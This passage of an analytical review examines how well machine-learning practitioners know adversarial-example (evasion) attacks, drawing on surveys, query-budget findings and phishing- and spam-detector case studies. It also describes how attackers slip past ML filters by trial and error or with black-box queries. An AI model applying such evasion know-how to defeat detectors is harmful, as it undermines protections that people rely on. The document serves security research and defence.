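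A survey that used only the term "adversarial examples" would miss security researchers who have always called them evasion attacks, and perhaps mathematicians who know the min–max problem from robust optimisation.

People can also recognise the word "adversarial" but associate it with generative adversarial networks. In these, one network makes artificial data while a second tries to tell it from real data, and "adversarial" refers to this contest rather than an attack. Kakkad and colleagues nevertheless begin their review of defences against adversarial machine learning with the paper that introduced these networks. If a published review can confuse the two meanings, a researcher who ticks "heard of it" might have either in mind. Bieringer and colleagues added obscure terms to their form to catch people who overstated their knowledge, and a survey of researchers could usefully include a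 similar check for "adversarial".

Field's abstract makes instrumental convergence sound far more obscure than it was among respondents. It reports that only 21% "had heard of" the term, but that is the share who knew it "well" or "a fair amount", as the body of the paper explains before repeating the mistake in its discussion. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The remaining 63% had at most heard of it.

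The column for academics is probably also based on fewer people than it appears to be. Field gives the occupations as 66.3%, 16.3%, 9.3% and 8.1%. These percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111, but they do match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, and Field mentions that only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey. If there were 57 academics, sampling error alone would make the 26% for empirical risk minimisation compatible with anything from about 17% to 39%. The sample was also not random, because 90% of those invited did not respond and people interested in AI safety may have been keener to take part.

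### Counting papers

The literature on adversarial examples is large. Carlini (2018) compiled a reading list for people who emailed asking how to start on evasion attacks. The page, last updated in November 2019, also links to an unfiltered list of "1000+" papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the unfiltered list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025.

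Waseda University has continued the original list with a program trained on its entries to identify papers that belong. The program added 2,806 papers between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026, or about 240 a month. The original list grew by an average of at most about 180 papers a month over the six years before.

Some of that growth may have little to do with adversarial examples in the narrow sense. The entries for August 2026 include a new way to make altered pictures transfer between models and physical adversarial examples against programs that detect people in thermal images, but they also cover jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned document collections. One entry compares programs that detect machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The program that selects papers includes any it scores at 40% or higher, so the list probably contains a few irrelevant papers.

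Rando and colleagues describe how research on attacks has moved from small changes to images towards language models, where people often find the best attacks by hand instead of through optimisation. A doctoral student can now publish on jailbreaks without computing an input gradient. The number of papers could therefore keep rising while the share of new researchers who know the earlier work on images falls.

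The total is also small compared with everything else that researchers write. To collect defences for AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues put 612,495 papers from ten years through a simple filter. Just over 10,000 seemed related to adversarial examples, about one in 60, and a second filter left 1,652 that seemed to be about defending against them. Somebody who read 50 of the 612,495 papers at random would have a 43% chance of seeing none on the subject, and somebody who read 250 would have a 1.5% chance. Researchers don't read at random, though, and those who work on image recognition will have come across far more of these papers than those who work on scheduling, for example.

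The number of papers also doesn't show how many researchers work on the subject, because the same team often writes several. Two groups of co-authors appear twice in the August 2026 entries alone. Citations of the founding papers have the same problem, and they are also an unreliable measure of familiarity. An author can cite *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* after reading only its abstract, and someone who knows the paper well but works on something else may never cite it.

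Still, a subject with well over 10,000 papers is not obscure. Most people who publish at NeurIPS or ICML have probably come across the altered panda, but the number of papers doesn't show how many of them could explain it for five minutes.

### Teaching, and what specialists know

There is less evidence from textbooks and courses. The further reading in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) includes a book called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a software library from IBM, a contest sponsored by Google Brain, and research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and IBM. Students who want to specialise have plenty of material, but a specialist book mostly reaches people who already know they want it. A better measure would be how many general machine-learning courses spend an hour on adversarial examples, but nobody seems to have counted. Kakkad and colleagues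 call for security to become part of machine-learning courses, so they evidently think there is too little of it now.

Even if the standard course covered adversarial examples, academics might not be familiar with them. Field took empirical risk minimisation from Stanford's teaching material, and about a quarter of the academics had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

Researchers who publish defences against adversarial examples are at the other end of the range. They can write down the mathematics, which puts them on the highest of the four steps that Bieringer and colleagues used for practitioners. Yet Carlini, in an essay on whether defences were improving, argued that everyone in the field still had to learn what a proper evaluation requires, and that people outside it had to learn that such evaluations are difficult and take extra experience. Later analysis overturned more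 than thirty published defences, which supports his view, although he does not blame ignorance alone. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, because a broken defence is difficult to publish.

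## Whether familiarity changes concern and protection

People who regret how little practitioners know about adversarial examples usually assume that this ignorance leaves models undefended. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* argues that security depends on what individual practitioners know, because companies lack adequate standards for securing models, and that practitioners know little about security, largely because universities teach them little about it. If this argument is right, teaching people about adversarial examples should lead to more defences.

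Another explanation is that practitioners leave models undefended because they think nobody will attack them in this way, and they may be right. The organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed ranked adversarial examples near the bottom of their worries. Both explanations can be partly true, but they predict different things about people who already know of the attack. Most of those people should have a defence if ignorance is the main obstacle, whereas many should have none, and be able to give a good reason, if the main obstacle is a judgement that an attack is unlikely.

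### Do people who know more worry more?

Kathrin Grosse and four co-authors questioned 139 people for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the largest survey on this question. Of the respondents, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% (40 people) about adversarial machine learning in general.

The share among practitioners in general is probably lower. The team recruited partly through online communities, including one for users of ART, a library of ready-made attacks. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Counting those nine as lacking the knowledge lowers the share only to 27%, but others may have ignored the invitation for the same reasons. As many as 35 of the 139 may also have been academics with no industry experience.

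The 40 people who knew about adversarial machine learning rated the real attacks on the list as more relevant to their work than the other 99 did. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly for an invented attack, in which altered training data deletes the model, so the 40 were not just rating everything highly.

More familiar respondents also reported more protective measures (p = 0.0024). But the questionnaire covered general measures, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and a procedure for responding to incidents. A company could have all of these and still run a classifier that fails against the fast gradient sign method, so the result does not show that familiarity leads to adversarial training or any other defence against adversarial examples.

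It also does not show whether knowledge or concern came first. The paper compares this to the chicken and the egg, since knowledge may cause concern, but worried people may also read about attacks. Organisations further along in using AI had more measures in place, and the comparison of the 40 with the 99 did not account for this. If people who know about attacks tend to work at such organisations, their knowledge may have made little difference to the measures.

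Some results from the same survey favour the rival explanation. People who thought an attack on their systems likely in the next 12 months had more measures in place, and those at IT security companies, who deal with real opponents, rated evasion as more relevant than other participants did. The team also asked about the most pressing security challenges in participants' daily work before naming any attack. Participants mentioned evasion three times and ordinary security problems 35 times, so at least 37 of the 40 people who knew about adversarial machine learning did not name evasion.

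Kakkad and colleagues report a more specific pattern among their 12 professionals. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security and with education in privacy, but not with a background in machine learning. The summary table has both a "yes" and a "no" for privacy, which is consistent with the text because the "yes" is for education and the "no" is for work experience. However, there are problems with the calculations.

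Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Its p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a table of counts at least as unlikely as the observed one. They instead calculated the probability of only the observed table and counted anything below 0.05 as a correlation. That probability can be small even when there is no correlation. For example, a fair coin tossed 1,000 times has only a 2.5% chance of landing heads exactly 500 times, but that result wouldn't suggest the coin is biased. Three of their figures are also wrong even as probabilities of the observed table.

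| Background | Figure in the paper | Probability of the observed table | Correct p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, work experience | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Machine learning, work experience | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Privacy, work experience | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Security, education | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine learning, education | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Privacy, education | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

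The p-values in the last column are calculated from the published counts, and none is below 0.05. (The counts for machine-learning education come from an appendix table with a different question number but a matching result.) Six independent tests at that threshold have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a single value below 0.05 could have been one. The contrast between security and machine learning also disappears, because education in either gives the same p-value.

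The study measured "concern" by asking participants to rate how relevant security is to machine learning. Only one of the seven people with security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without it, which doesn't fit the paper's suggestion that a security background makes practitioners more concerned. With only 12 participants, the study can't settle the question.

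### People who know and still have no defence

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) examined why defences are missing. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, hired through the freelancing platform Upwork for $89 each. The job advertisement did not mention security, so people interested in the subject had no special reason to apply. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and some confused it with generative adversarial networks. Only one of the 21 had implemented a defence.

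"Nearly half" of the 21 people knew nothing about the subject, which means at most ten. At least 11 therefore knew something about it, and at least ten of those had no defence, so ignorance of the attack can't be the only obstacle to protection.

However, their knowledge was often limited. Three participants had learned about the subject at university, two in courses that consisted mostly of reading papers and one in two or three lectures. Each could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence concretely. These three would probably count as familiar with attacks in a survey, although they could not have protected a model without learning more.

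Mink and colleagues sort the barriers into three groups: exposure to the subject, assessment of the risk, and implementation of a defence. Exposure depended largely on chance, because participants learned what their projects, compliance training and degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses taught them about passwords and phishing. Several had come across adversarial machine learning only through podcasts, Reddit or similar sources, and research papers were hard to follow or apply. The exception was a participant who worked on military data for a defence contractor, had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security, and recalled a task that explicitly involved such attacks.

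Most participants also had no way of judging their own risk. Almost nobody tested models against an attacker before release, and nobody monitored them for attacks afterwards. One participant promised colleagues a treat if they could break a new model, but people typing in odd inputs are unlikely to find the small, precise changes that a gradient attack finds. Another worked for a company whose models outsiders could query over the internet, so an attacker could have sent altered inputs as an ordinary customer. This participant believed an adversarial example was possible only if somebody broke into the company's back end.

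Even a well-informed engineer would have faced barriers to implementing defences. Machine-learning and security teams rarely worked together, deadlines were short, and usually nobody was responsible for protecting the model. The defence contractor's employee estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists. Some participants expected clients to accept a less accurate model if the threat was serious, but one said a bank would not, because lower accuracy means losing money. Many said they would look for a ready-made defence in the software they already used, but none of them knew of one.

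Teaching would help with the first group of barriers and correct mistakes like the one about the back end. It would not extend deadlines or recover the accuracy lost through adversarial training, and the defences give only partial protection.

The interviews were designed to find out what prevents people from defending their systems, and they can't show how many of the 21 systems needed defending. Participants worked on models of sales, property values and a country's public finances, among other things. It is often hard to see how an outsider could alter the inputs to such a model, or why anyone would try.

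### Reasons for calling evasion irrelevant

The survey of 139 people has better evidence on whether practitioners have thought the matter through. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* gave participants a two-sentence description of each attack, without its name, and asked them to explain their rating. Among those who considered evasion irrelevant, the most common reasons were:

| Reason | Times given |
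|---|---|
| An attacker could not get at the input data | 11 |
| The attack does not matter in this use case | 10 |
| No attacker would have a motive | 7 |
| Some defence is already in place | 4 |
| The attack is too hard | 3 |

These kinds of reasons are sensible. If a model processes only measurements from a company's own machines, an outsider has no picture or message to alter. One participant, who worked with podcast audio stored by several distributors, thought an attacker would have to corrupt the copies at more than one of them.

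But a reason that seems sensible can still rest on a mistake. A further five replies confused evasion with poisoning, for example by saying that the training data were of high quality. One person who claimed to have a defence listed multifactor login, access controls, logging and encryption, none of which stops a customer from uploading an altered picture. The person Mink and colleagues interviewed about the back end would presumably also have ticked "no access". Where this happens, both explanations apply, since practitioners judge the attack unlikely only because they misunderstand it.

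Some of the people who rated evasion as relevant were also confused about it. Six did not regard it as a security issue, and one suggested that it might be a case of overfitting. They recognised that a model can fail on slightly changed inputs but were not thinking of an attacker.

### How many models can an outsider reach?

A second survey gives a rough check on the most common reason, lack of access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do. They advertised the survey partly in a machine-learning security community, but most of the questions were about how people use AI, so it drew on a wider group than the earlier survey.

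About 48% of participants said outsiders could not query their model, and 39.5% said they could. Only 7.7% made the model itself public. The conditions for white-box evasion, in which an attacker has the model and can submit inputs, held for 4.1% of participants, while 34.6% met the conditions for an attacker who can submit inputs but doesn't have the model. Participants who skipped a relevant question count as not meeting the conditions, so the true shares may be higher. "No access" is therefore a good reason for about half of these models, but not for at least a third of them.

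Most attacks in the research literature assume a more powerful attacker than that. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries companies allow with the number that published black-box attacks need. In a review of 11 such attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, yet only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% had no limit.

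This mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000, and about 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000. Attacks that transfer from a substitute model may need very few queries or none. It is much less realistic to assume that an attacker can read the parameters of an ordinary company's model.

Being able to query a model does not guarantee a successful attack. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds the attacks less effective against real cloud services. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks.

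In the survey of 271 people, knowledge of AI security did not correlate with whether outsiders could reach the model, how many queries they could make or what output they received. The team set a strict threshold (p below 0.0009) because they ran 56 such tests, so they could have missed a weak relationship. The finding makes sense, since a translation service, for example, has to accept text from its customers however much its engineers know about attacks. Their knowledge might still affect whether they harden the model.

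### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest defence of the doubt about motive. The idea came from a 2022 seminar on machine learning security, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Some co-authors worked at Meta and Norton, which gave the team a view of systems that academics rarely see.

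They argue on economic grounds that an attacker chooses the cheapest method that works, and a defender spends money on stopping the most likely attacks. If simple tricks still get past a detector, the attacker has no reason to optimise an attack, and the defender has no reason to prepare for optimised attacks. Gilmer and his co-authors had made a similar argument about attackers who are free to choose their input. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

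Facebook's spam detector shows why attacking a whole system is harder than attacking a model. Each of its four layers combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach, and a spammer who fooled the neural network would still have to get past the rest of the system. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which action led to a block. A method such as the Boundary Attack, which needs an answer after every small step, would make little progress against it.

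The team also examined a commercial phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades, and no evidence that anyone had used gradients. The project website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages from this case study.

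The choice of pages weakens this evidence. All 9,000 were close to the decision boundary, but a strong attack pushes an input well past it, as happened with the altered panda. If somebody had optimised a phishing page until the detector confidently called it harmless, that page would not have been included. The case study is good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble for a modern detector, but it only weakly supports the claim that nobody uses more elaborate ones.

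In a 2021 contest, skilled entrants could choose how to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, and the aim was to use as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the resources an attack requires, because it leaves out people's time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

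*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects intruders on a network, cites the 2023 paper for the lack of concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system. It repeats that finding without a new search for incidents. It adds that outsiders can't see the model and that the features of network traffic constrain one another, which makes them hard to alter freely.

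The claim in the paper's title is also narrower than it may sound. An attacker can find adversarial examples without gradients by making random changes, as Evans's group did with malicious PDF files. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) allows for this kind of attacker, whose search would be much the same as in its gradient attack, but with changes picked at random. So a defender who is confident that nobody will compute gradients may still need to worry about evasion.

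### Recorded attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that went wrong, and found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples. Surveys can pick up cases that never became public. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 24 of the 139 participants (17.3%) said that somebody had circumvented an AI system or workflow of theirs. Their descriptions break down as follows:

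| What the participant described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned autonomous vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third described people who deliberately spam a recruitment system to improve their chances of finding a job, which is closer to what the spammers of 2004 did than to the altered panda image.

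At least one more case appears in the answers to a different question. One participant had seen users post various comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then share their findings so that others could get past the filters. This is evasion by trial and error, but the paper quotes it under membership inference and does not count it among the three cases.

Catalogues of known attacks need careful reading because many entries are demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed case studies from ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's list of attacks on AI systems, along with well-known papers that claimed to be practical. It counted a case as real only if the attacker intended harm and the target was an organisation outside academia that did not want the attack. Many cases failed this test, including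 some in which academics had attacked a live product without malice and it was unclear who else would want to.

Mink and colleagues give the strongest example in these sources. Malicious attackers got past the face recognition in use at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, and impersonated victims in financial systems. The description is too brief to tell whether they made small changes to a picture or showed the system a different one, so the case fits the broad definition of an adversarial example but may not fit the narrow one.

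The short list of incidents could mean that attackers rarely bother with adversarial examples, or that victims rarely notice them. None of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, and customers are unlikely to complain about a change designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients, although they can't yet prove it, and support research on forensic methods that could recognise adversarial examples after the fact. Until such methods exist, the lack of recorded cases supports the practitioners' judgement but can't confirm it.

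Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), including Apruzzese, think the way to settle the matter is to find out first whether attacks that fool a model also fool the people who use it, not to ask how aware practitioners are. A phishing page that gets past a detector does no harm if everyone who opens it can see that it is fake. Evidence that users fall for such pages would give practitioners a reason to act, which knowledge of the attack alone does not.

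### A legal requirement

In the European Union, practitioners no longer decide entirely for themselves whether to protect their systems. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, names poisoning and evasion among the attacks that technical measures should address "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider those two words crucial because their survey found that many systems give outsiders no opportunity for a particular attack. A rule requiring protection against evasion everywhere would make some companies pay for a defence, and perhaps lose accuracy, to prevent an attack that outsiders have no opportunity to carry out.

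They also argue that regulation is necessary because knowledge of security had no detectable influence on how exposed a system was. This is less convincing, since exposure often comes with the product, and a law can't make a translation service stop accepting text. A better argument for the requirement is that it obliges companies to assess the risk, which almost none of the people in the 21 interviews had done. Familiarity matters for that assessment, even if it rarely leads to a defence by itself. If nobody at a company knows that an attacker can send an altered input without breaking into the back end, the company will wrongly conclude that it needs no protection.
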